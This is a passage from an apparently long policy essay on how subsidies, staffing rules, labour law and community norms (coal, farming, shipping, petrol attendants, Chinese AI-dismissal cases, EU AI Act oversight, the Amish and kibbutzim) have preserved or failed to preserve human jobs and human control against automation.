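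Still, *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* concludes that a faster exit would have been much cheaper and would have made room for new industries. For most of the sixty years, the subsidies had delayed the loss of miners' jobs, but by 2018 they were preserving very little coal production. EURACOAL's *Germany (7th ed.)* reports that the last two mines produced 2.8 million tonnes that year, while Germany imported 46.7 million.

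### Farms that survived without most of their workers

Farming receives far more support than coal ever did. According to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026), total support in 56 countries passed 950 billion dollars in 2025, nearly 15 per cent more than in 2023.

The OECD measures support to producers as a share of gross farm receipts, which include the support itself. If a tariff doubles the price of milk, for example, half of what a dairy farmer receives counts as support. *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años* (Ruíz Simón, 2026) gives the averages for 2023 to 2025. Support made up 52 per cent of receipts in Iceland, more than 40 per cent in Norway, Switzerland and South Korea, and more than 35 per cent in Japan. In the EU it was 17.4 per cent, down from nearly 30 per cent at the start of the century, and in the United States it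 was 8 per cent, down from nearly 20 per cent.

Heavy support has not kept people in farming. In Japan, the number of people working mainly on their own family farms fell from about 2.4 million in 2000 to about 1.1 million in 2024, when their average age was 69. In the United States, the number of people working on farms, including farmers and their families, fell from about 9.9 million in 1950 to about 3.2 million in 2000, while farm output more than doubled.

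Decades of support did not prevent a large decline in jobs, though the numbers might have fallen faster without it. In Japan, young people's reluctance to take over farms probably contributed to the decline as much as machinery did.

One reason is the way governments pay farmers. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) sorts payments by what they depend on, such as output, purchased inputs, land, animals or income, and no category is based on the number of people employed. Some input payments reduce the cost of buildings and equipment, which makes it cheaper to replace workers. Payments per hectare also encourage mechanisation, because a farmer with a bigger tractor can work more hectares and collect more.

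Price support is even harder to link to jobs. The OECD points out that governments cannot attach conditions to it, because they cannot exclude a farmer from a higher market price. It makes up about 28 per cent of producer support in the EU, according to FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026). Across the 54 countries in the OECD's 2025 study, only 23 per cent of support came with any conditions, mostly a duty to obey existing rules.

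Much of the money spent on farm subsidies does not stay with farmers. The OECD cites an estimate that only a quarter of spending on input subsidies becomes extra income for them. Suppliers of fuel, seed and fertiliser gain from the rest. Payments linked to land tend to raise rents and land prices, which helps landowners and makes it harder for newcomers to start farming.

Support has therefore preserved farmland, output and the remaining farmers' incomes more than it has preserved farm work. It has also helped many families stay in charge of their farms, so human control of farming has lasted much better than human labor in it.

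Food security is the most common defence of this spending. A country that stops farming its land cannot quickly start again if a war or an export ban cuts off imports, and food stockpiles eventually run out. That is a good reason to keep land, skills and equipment in use, but not necessarily to keep prices high. *La OCDE alerta del lado oscuro de las subvenciones al campo* (Arce, 2026) reports an OECD warning that measures which alter prices can weaken farmers' incentive to adapt, keep less efficient farms going and leave the sector more vulnerable to the next crisis. If machines can grow the food, a government can meet its food security target with very few farm workers.

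### Textile quotas and the work that was hardest to protect

The Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 let rich countries set quotas on textiles and clothing from individual poorer countries. It built on cotton agreements from the early 1960s, and the last quotas under its successor ended on 1 January 2005.

The exporting countries' governments usually handed out the quota licences, so foreign firms often collected the extra profit, as in the quota column of the table. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated in *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States* (1994) that tariffs and quotas on clothing cost American buyers about $139,000 a year for each job saved, roughly ten times what a clothing worker earned. This is the cost to buyers only, so the net cost to the country was lower.

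American clothing manufacturers employed about 900,000 people in 1990 and fewer than 300,000 in 2004, when many of the quotas were still in force. Imports caused much of this loss because the protection had gaps. When one country reached its quota, manufacturers could move production to another, and the United States gave Mexico and the Caribbean easier access to its market.

Textile mills were easier to mechanise than sewing rooms. American mills produced more in the mid-1990s than in the early 1970s, with about a third fewer workers. Sewing still depended on manual labour, so low foreign wages gave importers a much larger cost advantage there. Protection did more for the mills, which could do without many of their workers, than for the sewing rooms.

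### American ships with American crews

The Jones Act, part of a 1920 American law, ties protection to workers more directly. It requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be built in the United States, belong mainly to Americans and have mostly American crews. Separate safety rules, not the Jones Act, determine how many people a ship needs.

An American-built tanker costs about four times as much as one built abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hufbauer and Elliott estimated that in 1990, protecting American shipping cost buyers about $415,000 for each job saved.

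A rule like this can keep crews American without preserving a large fleet. The ocean-going fleet that met the Act's requirements fell from 193 ships in 2000 to 99 in 2018. When shipping is expensive, customers send goods by road, rail or pipeline, or buy from abroad. Hawaii and Puerto Rico have fewer alternatives and bear more of the cost. The Act also covers thousands of river barges and tugs, and it may have preserved more jobs there.

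Supporters defend the Act mainly because the navy would need civilian sailors and shipyards in a long war. But in 2017 a government working group found that the country was about 1,800 qualified mariners short of what a prolonged operation would require. The shortage might well be worse without the Act, though a century of protection had not prevented it.

The United States also pays for this capacity directly. Under the Maritime Security Program, owners of 60 American-flagged ships in international trade receive about 5 million dollars a year per ship to keep them available to the armed forces. The ships employ about 2,400 mariners, so the programme costs roughly 125,000 dollars a year per job. That is expensive, but taxpayers can see the cost, and an owner who withdraws a ship stops receiving the money.

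### Paying for jobs instead of products

A government that wants to preserve jobs can link its support to the payroll, as Italy did when it tied cooperatives' tax benefits to labour's share of costs. EU countries that limit large farm payments may deduct a farm's wage bill before applying the limit, which lets farms with more employees keep more of their payments. The deduction reduces the penalty for employing people, but it does not pay farms to hire anyone.

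Suppose each of the 3,000 shirt workers costs 40,000 a year, and machines could replace half of them for 25,000 each. The factories would save 15,000 on each job they automated, so the government would have to pay at least 15,000 per worker to prevent it. If the government cannot tell which jobs are at risk, it must pay for all 3,000, at a total cost of 45 million, or 30,000 for each of the 1,500 jobs saved. If the price of the machines later falls to 10,000, the cost per job saved doubles to 60,000. These payments are in addition to the 180 million that covers the gap with foreign factories.

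The American Paycheck Protection Program shows how expensive poor targeting can be. During the pandemic, the government lent firms about 800 billion dollars and cancelled most of the debt, largely on condition that they spent the money on wages. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that preserving one job for a year cost between 169,000 and 258,000 dollars, and that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The government had to act within weeks, so a permanent scheme could probably target its spending better.

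Supporting workers often costs less than preserving their jobs. Germany paid older miners an allowance when they left the industry before retirement age. The federal share of these payments was about 1.06 billion euros between 2009 and 2018, according to Umweltbundesamt. Total support for hard coal from 2009 to 2019 was more than 15.5 billion euros. The allowance protected miners' incomes and made it easier to close the mines.

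A government will probably pay longest to preserve jobs when it needs the workers themselves. It can get food from a farm with hardly any workers, but today's navy needs mariners, and a ship without a crew cannot supply them. Even this reason to pay would weaken if ships no longer needed crews.

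## Can rules that require human workers keep people in charge?

A government can keep people in work at very little cost to the treasury by forbidding firms to operate without human workers. Customers then pay for those workers through higher prices.

### How regulation covers extra costs

Regulators can let high costs persist by limiting entry. Until 1980, a new American haulage firm had to show that the public needed its service before it could open a route, so established firms could charge more. Nancy Rose estimated in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (1987) that union members received 65 to 76 per cent of the resulting gains as higher pay.

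Regulators of water and electricity companies often set prices to cover approved costs:

allowed revenue = approved running costs + allowed return × capital

A company with running costs of 60, capital of 500 and an allowed return of 8 per cent may collect 100 from its customers. If the regulator approves another worker at a cost of 1, the company may collect 101.

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this formula can favour machines. Suppose a clerk costs 10 a year, while a machine costs 100 to buy and 5 a year to run. If investors require 6 per cent, the machine costs 11 a year in total, so an ordinary firm would keep the clerk. But the regulated company is allowed to charge customers 8 a year for the capital and needs only 6 for its investors, so it gains 2 a year from the machine. It gains nothing from the clerk, whose wage it passes on to customers. Regulators can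 refuse to approve the machine. Economists disagree about how often companies overinvest in this way.

Licensing restricts a task to people with approved qualifications. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that about 29 per cent of American workers needed a government licence. A program cannot hold one, so licensing could keep AI out of some work. But it protects licence holders more than it protects the number of jobs. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) estimated that licensing reduced the supply of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent on average. Licensing also does not stop one professional from signing off work that software has done for a thousand clients, unless the rule specifies what the professional must do.

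### When every rival bears the same cost

Suppose attendants add 10 cents to the cost of a gallon of petrol. If every station in the state must have them, the price rises by about 10 cents and no station is at a disadvantage to the others. The rule can last as long as customers would lose more than 10 cents a gallon by driving to another state.

Petrol suits such a rule because most drivers fill up close to home. New Jersey has banned self-service since 1949, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73 per cent of residents preferred to have an attendant fill the tank. The ban probably preserves only some of the jobs at each station, since Basker, Foster and Klimek found in *Customer-Employee Substitution* (2017) that self-service stations elsewhere had about a quarter fewer attendants per pump.

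Oregon had a similar ban from 1951. It relaxed the ban in rural areas first, and in 2023 it allowed self-service throughout the state, which left New Jersey as the only state with a general ban. In Oregon's more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them. Station owners had complained that they could not find enough attendants, a complaint that would carry less weight if AI left more people looking for work.

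Railways have a closer substitute in lorries. In 2016 the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a minimum crew of two for most trains, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 under a new president. A court overturned that decision in 2021, and the agency issued a two-person rule in 2024, with exceptions for some small railways. Several railways challenged the rule in court. The industry argues that it will send freight to the roads, where lorries may soon need no driver. Driverless lorries began carrying freight in Texas in 2025. If the railways are right, a rule that covers trains but not lorries could eventually eliminate the jobs of both train crews and lorry drivers.

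A union contract can work like a law if it covers enough competitors. The dockworkers' contract for the American east and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated terminals and allows semi-automated machinery only with guarantees on jobs. Ports from Maine to Texas therefore cannot undercut each other by dismissing their crane drivers. But ports on the west coast have a different union and some automated terminals, and a container bound for Chicago can arrive through either coast or through Canada.

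Airlines cannot easily avoid the rule requiring two pilots, because American and European regulators both enforce it. Manufacturers had hoped to let one pilot rest while the other flew alone during the cruise, but a 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Airliners also used to carry a flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force found that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and the engineers gradually disappeared. A staffing rule that depends on safety can lose its justification when the machines improve. New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline also began as a safety measure, but it has survived decades of safe self-service in other states because residents like it.

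Therapy is perhaps the protected service that clients can most easily replace with AI. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions. Nevada passed a similar law that year. These laws stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with a chatbot, but an unhappy person can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot at home for little or no money. Therapists could therefore keep their exclusive right to the work and still lose clients.

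### China puts a price on dismissal

China's government wants firms to adopt AI quickly without causing mass unemployment. Its national AI Plus programme aims for 70 per cent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 (Scanlon, *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, 2026). More than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025 (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026).

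Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with severance pay, if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed materially. A technology company in Beijing used this provision to dismiss an employee after AI took over the job. The arbitrator ruled against the company, in a case the city's labour bureau published in December 2025. As Stephen G. explains in *China on AI Job Loss*, a material change had to be unforeseeable and come from something like a natural disaster or a new government policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company should first have considered changing the contract, retraining the employee or offering another post. It had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000).

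A court in Hangzhou used the same reasoning when AI replaced a quality-control supervisor. The court held that a technical upgrade was the company's own decision and awarded the supervisor 261,695 yuan (Sina, *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万*, 2026). The dispute lasted more than a year (Sina, *以AI替代为由优化员工合法吗*, 2026). Neither award gave the worker the job back.

In China, an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes double the normal severance, which is roughly a month's pay for each year of service, though the employee can ask to return instead. For a worker who has earned 10,000 yuan a month for eight years, a lawful dismissal costs 80,000 yuan and an unlawful one 160,000. If software can do the job for 2,000 a month, the firm saves 8,000 a month and recovers the extra 80,000 in ten months. If one dismissed worker in four brings a claim and the others accept ordinary severance, the average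 extra cost is 20,000, which the firm recovers in two and a half months. Stephen G. reports that many workers avoid arbitration, partly because they fear a record of it would deter future employers.

Firms can also avoid the Chinese rulings by never dismissing a permanent employee. They can leave posts empty when people go, use short contracts or hire through agencies. In Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), a contractor at a large internet firm in Hangzhou described how her employer told staff to use AI agents and then, from March, quietly let contractors go. The firm also began to hire fewer graduates. Because the rulings apply to existing employment contracts, they don't protect graduates who are never hired, and a job can disappear when its contract ends. By contrast, New Jersey's ban applies to the task of pumping petrol, so a station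 must replace an attendant who retires.

The rulings also have not stopped large layoffs. AP's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) describes a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

### The State Council's guidance

On 23 October 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidance dated 16 October that contains 18 measures on AI and employment. Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) prints the full text. In the sixth measure, the State Council tells officials to be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and to introduce it first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. It also encourages firms to give affected workers notice, help them move to other work and explore a "buffer period" before unemployment.

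The seventh measure has more force. When a project needs official approval to enter a market and could cause heavy job losses, officials must assess that risk in their review. This could let the government delay a fleet of robotaxis, for example, though the text does not require officials to reject a project that fails the assessment.

Much of the document promotes AI. The first measure calls for further work on AI Plus, and the second aims to make AI cheaper and easier for small firms to adopt. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) says that no body this senior had called so clearly for slower adoption before, but he thinks overall policy still strongly favours spreading AI. The economists he surveyed doubt there is money for retraining and better social security. One warned that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years.

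State firms might absorb some of the displaced workers, but Stephen G. doubts that local governments can afford this. Some already struggle to pay their own staff. They used to informally promise civil servants at least six months' wages a year, and now they promise at least three.

Informal pressure may restrain companies more than the written rules do. Scanlon reports that after taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis in 2024, the authorities froze approvals for new vehicles for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers. According to Semafor, Beijing has warned companies not to eliminate roles because of AI. Such pressure can work quickly against robotaxis, which everyone can see on the street, but it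 is much less effective against software that lets an office get by with fewer graduates each year.

### What does the required person do?

New Jersey bans self-service petrol, so stations employ attendants to do work that customers could do. The attendants decide nothing about the business, and the ban was never meant to put them in control. Many rules about AI are more ambitious and aim to keep a person in charge of the decision.

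The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act sets no general limit on how many cases one person may oversee or how quickly they may review them.

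People who check automated advice often follow it when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
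|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the cases in which the advice was wrong. They knew they were in an experiment, and nobody was pressing them to read hundreds of images in a morning.

Outside the laboratory, overseers may hardly intervene. From 2014, a computer program in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group. The program may have been right most of the time, but staff also had little time to question it, and some feared trouble with their superiors if they did.

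Competition can weaken rules that require human approval. If a doctor must approve each decision, insurers can't save the doctor's whole salary, but they can still save money by having the doctor spend less time on each claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a program had flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up payments for routine tests. Still, an insurer whose doctors read every file would have far higher costs than one whose doctors signed in batches, and both could claim that a doctor had made the decision.

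Courts can sometimes treat a decision as automated even when a person signs off on it. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

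Some overseers do use their judgement. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the program they used to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could form their own view because they had other information about the family.

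Active overseers can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined judges who could overrule a program's advice on bail. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the program would have. If AI keeps improving, more overseers will make worse decisions than the programs they oversee, and it will be harder to defend a rule on the grounds that they catch errors. Lawmakers could still want a person to decide because citizens can question and dismiss that person, but they would have to accept some extra mistakes.

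Pilots come closer to real control than most people whom the law requires to be present. The captain has final legal authority over the flight, and airlines regularly put pilots in simulators to practise for failures. This training costs money, but every airline has to pay for it. Airport security uses cheaper tests, in which software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags to check whether screeners are paying attention. Regulators could require similar tests for people who approve insurance refusals or benefit decisions, with cases containing known errors planted among the real ones. An insurer's doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim would miss nearly all the planted errors.

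## How do the Amish limit technology inside a market economy?

The Amish make rules about technology that bind only themselves, yet many of them sell to the public in competition with firms that can buy any machine they like. By contrast, the government rules that keep two pilots in the cockpit and attendants at New Jersey's petrol pumps bind every competitor.

The Amish are a Christian group that began in Switzerland and neighbouring regions in 1693, when followers of Jakob Ammann broke away from other Anabaptists (Protestants who baptise only adults). They moved to North America in the 18th and 19th centuries, and none remain in Europe. They wear plain clothes, speak a German dialect and travel by horse and buggy. In *Amish*, the sociologist Kraybill describes their central value as *Gelassenheit*, or yielding to God, the church and other people.

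### How a church district decides

The Amish have no national authority. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own *Ordnung*, a set of rules about dress, conduct and technology that is nearly always unwritten. According to Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, members review these rules twice a year before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop cannot decide for the district but can influence the pace of change by delaying a vote or ignoring a new device for a while.

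Much of the deciding happens between these meetings. Someone, often a business owner, starts using a device that the rules do not clearly cover. Other members watch what it does, discuss it and look at what neighbouring districts allow. After months or years, the district either accepts the device or asks its users to give it up. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) explains that people promise to obey the *Ordnung* for life when they join the church. The church can excommunicate anyone who breaks that promise, and other members will then shun them.

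The Amish judge a device mainly by what it might do to the community. One minister told the researcher Jameson Wetmore that they try to find out how an invention will "affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". They also keep some old technology, such as the buggy, because it sets them apart from other Americans, according to Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises Wetmore's 2007 article.

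Nolt thinks the Amish's main worry about technology is that it can make people independent of one another. Many districts therefore let members use things they are not allowed to own. An Amish man may pay a neighbour to drive him somewhere, but he has to ask, and he cannot leave whenever he likes. The rules are strictest in schools, fairly strict in homes, looser in workshops and loosest on distant building sites.

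### The telephone, the power line and the tractor

Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s. Several households shared each line, so neighbours could listen in. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish account of a quarrel that began when a woman overheard two others gossiping about her. In about 1910 the church told its members to remove their telephones. Some refused, and the church lost a fifth of its members in the resulting split, which also had other causes.

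The church had banned the telephone from the home, but people still needed to call a doctor or a customer. Families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes, and business owners later moved telephones closer to their workshops. An Amish man quoted by Peaceful Societies (2007) estimated that at least half of the Amish in the county had their own telephone by then, often in a heated shed.

Most districts also forbid connecting to the electricity grid but allow batteries. Nolt explains that a house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, so its owner has in effect accepted them all in advance. With batteries or bottled gas, the family must decide on each appliance and then find a way to power it. Workshops run saws and drills on compressed air from diesel engines. A minister told Wetmore that nobody has yet worked out how to run a television on compressed air. Some districts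 now allow inverters, which turn power from a diesel engine into ordinary current for tools such as adding machines. This weakens the barrier, because the same current could run a television.

Many Amish districts allow tractors at the barn, where they can power other machines, but not in the field. One reason, according to Amish America's *Why do Amish restrict tractor use?*, is that tractors resemble cars, and a farmer who gets used to driving a tractor may soon want a car. Farming with horses also supports Amish manufacturers of horse-drawn equipment and keeps money in the community (Stoltzfus 2022, *Amish Animal Traction*).

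These explanations may make the decisions sound more deliberate than they were. Billig and Zook (2017), in *The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill’s Riddle of Amish Culture*, argue that scholars too readily find a useful purpose behind every rule. The people who left the Lancaster church in about 1910 had accepted the telephone, so the church could not allow it afterwards without seeming to admit that they had been right. The same rivalry and a strict bishop contributed to the ban on grid electricity in 1920. In 1966 the church split again when bishops tried to ban farm equipment that some districts had been using for ten years. The community test evidently matters, but so do old quarrels, and a district finds it much harder to remove a device once its members depend on it.

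### A population that keeps growing

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, puts the Amish population of North America at about 421,200 adults and children in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. They live in 3,285 church districts, and in the past year they founded 43 settlements and lost none.

Hardly any of this growth comes from converts. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults. If everyone who joins marries another member, these two figures determine the size of the next generation.

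| Children per couple | Share who stay | Couples in the next generation, for every 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 213 |
| 5 | 50% | 125 |
| 2 | 85% | 85 |

With families of this size, the Amish could still grow in number if half their children left, whereas a group with two children per couple shrinks even if it keeps 85 per cent of them. The Young Center says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, but it grew by only 2.5 per cent in the past year, and at that rate doubling would take 28 years.

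### From farms to workshops

Limits on machinery did not shield Amish farms from competition. For most of the 20th century, the great majority of Amish households lived off small farms worked with horses. *Amish enterprise* (Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner, 2010) reports that by 2009 more than half got most of their income from other work. Many had turned to other work because they could not compete with highly mechanised farms, or could not afford the land, cattle and equipment to start farming. A small business needed less money and still let the family work together close to home.

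Kraybill and his co-authors counted about 9,000 Amish businesses with annual sales of at least $10,000, including furniture makers, builders, greenhouses and quilt shops. Most of the businesses with employees had fewer than a dozen. About a third sold mainly to other Amish people, a third sold only to outsiders, and the rest sold to both. Milk from a horse-powered farm sells for about the same price as other milk, but a buyer may pay extra for a table because an Amish carpenter made it.

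Amish businesses also have some unusually low costs. Relatives help out, and families that own no car or television can live on less. Members generally use church aid plans or special collections, rather than commercial health insurance, to pay large medical bills, and relatives care for old people at home. In about 2000, Kraybill put the cost of Amish schools at roughly $250 per pupil a year, when public schools often spent more than $4,000. The teachers, often young single women, earned $25 to $35 a day.

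The law lowers their costs further. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of groups like the Amish from Social Security, the public pension scheme, because they object to insurance and look after their own dependants. An Amish employer argued that his employees should be exempt too, but lost in the Supreme Court in 1982. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers. An ordinary American employer pays 7.65 per cent of wages towards Social Security and Medicare. If wages take 40 of every 100 in sales, the exemption saves an Amish employer about 3, roughly what it might cost to keep people in charge of decisions in the earlier example. In return, members give up the benefits, so their families and church support them in old age.

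### Do Amish businesses really last longer?

Fewer than 10 per cent of Amish businesses fail in their first five years, compared with about half of all small American businesses, according to Kraybill and colleagues. CNNMoney's *Why Amish businesses don't fail* (2010) cites a 2009 report by Kraybill that found failure rates of 2.6 to 4.2 per cent in several settlements. Evidence from other areas came from interviews with loan officers, accountants and others like them.

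The true gap between the Amish and national failure rates may well be smaller than reported. Kraybill and Wesner (2011), in *Sources of enterprise success in Amish communities*, acknowledge that their methods did not let them track firms over time, and people tend to forget small ventures that closed quickly. About a fifth of the businesses have no full-time employees apart from unpaid relatives, and a carpenter who works beside the house with little debt can survive a bad year that would close a shop with rent and wages to pay. A fair test would follow Amish and other businesses of the same size and trade from the day they opened. Even if the Amish failure rate were twice as high as reported, it would still be less than half the national rate.

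The church may stop a successful business from growing. MIT Technology Review reports that bishops limit the size of companies, often to about ten employees, and may make an owner sell a firm that outgrows the limit. Owners often lend their profits cheaply to other members. The limit keeps wealth and influence from concentrating in a few hands. Some districts apply it loosely, since some Amish firms have 30 employees. Larger Amish firms often take in more than $5 million a year.

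### What the Amish need from everyone else

The Amish way of life depends on an outside economy that has accepted most of the things they refuse. The Amish have no doctors of their own, so they use outside clinics and hospitals. They also need outside customers. Their growing population needs land, which is one reason they keep founding settlements. They are pacifists who can avoid military service, so other Americans defend the country. Some Amish cooperatives hire outside managers, who may drive and use computers.

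The Amish also depend on the courts. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16 and fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children at home after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated the families' religious freedom. It gave weight to the group's long history and evidence that its members supported themselves. It also said that a way of life chosen for purely secular reasons would not qualify. A new community that wanted to raise its children without AI could not expect the same protection unless its reasons were religious.

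### ChatGPT by flip phone

Some Amish business owners use AI. New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes the Wengerd family of Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. Lewis Wengerd, who works for a concrete contractor, needed to research an excavator but had no computer at hand. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts that he called a number that let him talk to ChatGPT on his flip phone.

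Others use chatbots at work to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré reports that Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking firm employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The article also quotes his cousin John, who is glad that he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

Such users are a small minority. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Holmes County is also more open to new technology than many Amish areas.

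The Amish have usually controlled technology by controlling devices. For about 20 years, one supplier has sold Amish and similar businesses perhaps 400 computers a year with a limited set of programs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some communities banned even these. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes how ministers in one settlement, trying to get mobile phones away from building crews, debated a "black-box phone", a landline-style handset in a plywood box that connects to the mobile network but cannot send texts. AI is harder to control this way because it can reach people through devices the church has already approved, including an ordinary telephone.

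The rules also don't require people to do the work. Nolt describes an Amish manufacturer who refuses to have a mobile phone but runs a shop with state-of-the-art machining equipment, and Amish America mentions robotics at a firm that made horse-drawn implements. A district that worries about gossip, television and pride may not object to software that replaces a bookkeeper. People have largely run Amish businesses so far, but members have more say over which technologies they allow than over how many jobs remain once those technologies are in use.

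### Why most kibbutzim stopped sharing equally

The Israeli kibbutz is a useful comparison because most kibbutzim gave up their central rule. Members of these communities traditionally owned property together and shared income equally, whatever work they did, but by 2010 roughly seven in ten kibbutzim had begun paying members different amounts.

The economist Ran Abramitzky explains the change in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). An engineer who earned the same as a dishwasher could earn much more in Tel Aviv, and Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members were the most likely to leave. Shared wealth kept some of them from leaving, because they could not take their share with them. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, members of many kibbutzim had less to lose by leaving, and the kibbutzim that remained rich were more likely to keep equal sharing. Belief had also weakened, since the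 founders' children had been born into the life rather than choosing it.

The Amish avoid part of this problem by letting people keep what they earn. A talented furniture maker can become fairly rich and stay in the church, while a talented kibbutz engineer had to leave the kibbutz to become rich. But private property cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, own property in common and had about 450 colonies in North America by 2010. Like the Amish, they have a strong shared faith and large families, and a member who leaves has to start again with little. Kibbutz children, by contrast, went to modern schools, spoke the national language and could find work in a nearby city.

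The Amish may face a milder version of the same strain as their businesses grow. Billig and Zook think the move away from farming will change Amish society radically, because successful business owners become a new class that could use its money and experience to challenge the bishops. Districts are already more likely to accept an innovation when a rich or respected member introduces it.

### What it costs to stay, and to leave

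Amish children normally finish school at about 14, and Kraybill notes that their lessons leave out science. They cannot enter most professions unless they study later, which few do. Women can vote and nominate ministers but cannot become ministers themselves. A baptised member who leaves may lose contact with parents, friends and customers all at once.

Teenagers have a few years of relative freedom before they decide whether to be baptised, and those who never join do not face formal shunning. Yet Kraybill, quoted by Billig and Zook, calls the choice partly an illusion, because everything in their upbringing leads them towards the church. Kraybill reports that the share who join rose from around 50 per cent to over 90 per cent over several decades, and he takes this as a sign of vitality. Zook, who grew up Amish, and Billig suggest instead that Amish schools now prepare children less well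 for life anywhere else, though the retention rate alone cannot establish which explanation is right.

One judge, William Douglas, raised a similar concern in *Yoder*. He pointed out that the case had been about the parents' wishes, although the children would live with the result. Only one of the three children had told the court that she agreed with her parents, and Douglas wanted to hear from the other two.

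## How do sheltered organisations lose their protection?

Most sheltered organisations own something that outsiders would pay for, so the people who control them may decide to end the protection themselves. Someone who leaves the Amish church, by contrast, has no share in it to sell. Protection can also end if a government or parent body stops covering the losses, or if managers adopt their rivals' methods while the organisation keeps its legal form.

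### Twenty-eight million layoffs

For decades, a job in a Chinese state firm lasted for life and usually came with housing, a pension and medical care. State banks lent to loss-making firms so they could keep paying wages. By the mid-1990s many of those loans had gone bad, and in 1997 the Communist Party decided to keep the largest state firms and merge, close or sell the smaller ones.

China's state-sector employment, which includes schools, hospitals and government offices, fell from about 113 million in 1995 to about 72 million in 2002. A 2004 government white paper reported 28 million layoffs at state firms between 1998 and 2003. Many of these workers kept a formal tie to their employer for up to three years and drew a small allowance from a "re-employment centre". John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai (2006) surveyed five large cities and found that unemployment had reached double figures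 in all five, with women and older workers hit hardest.

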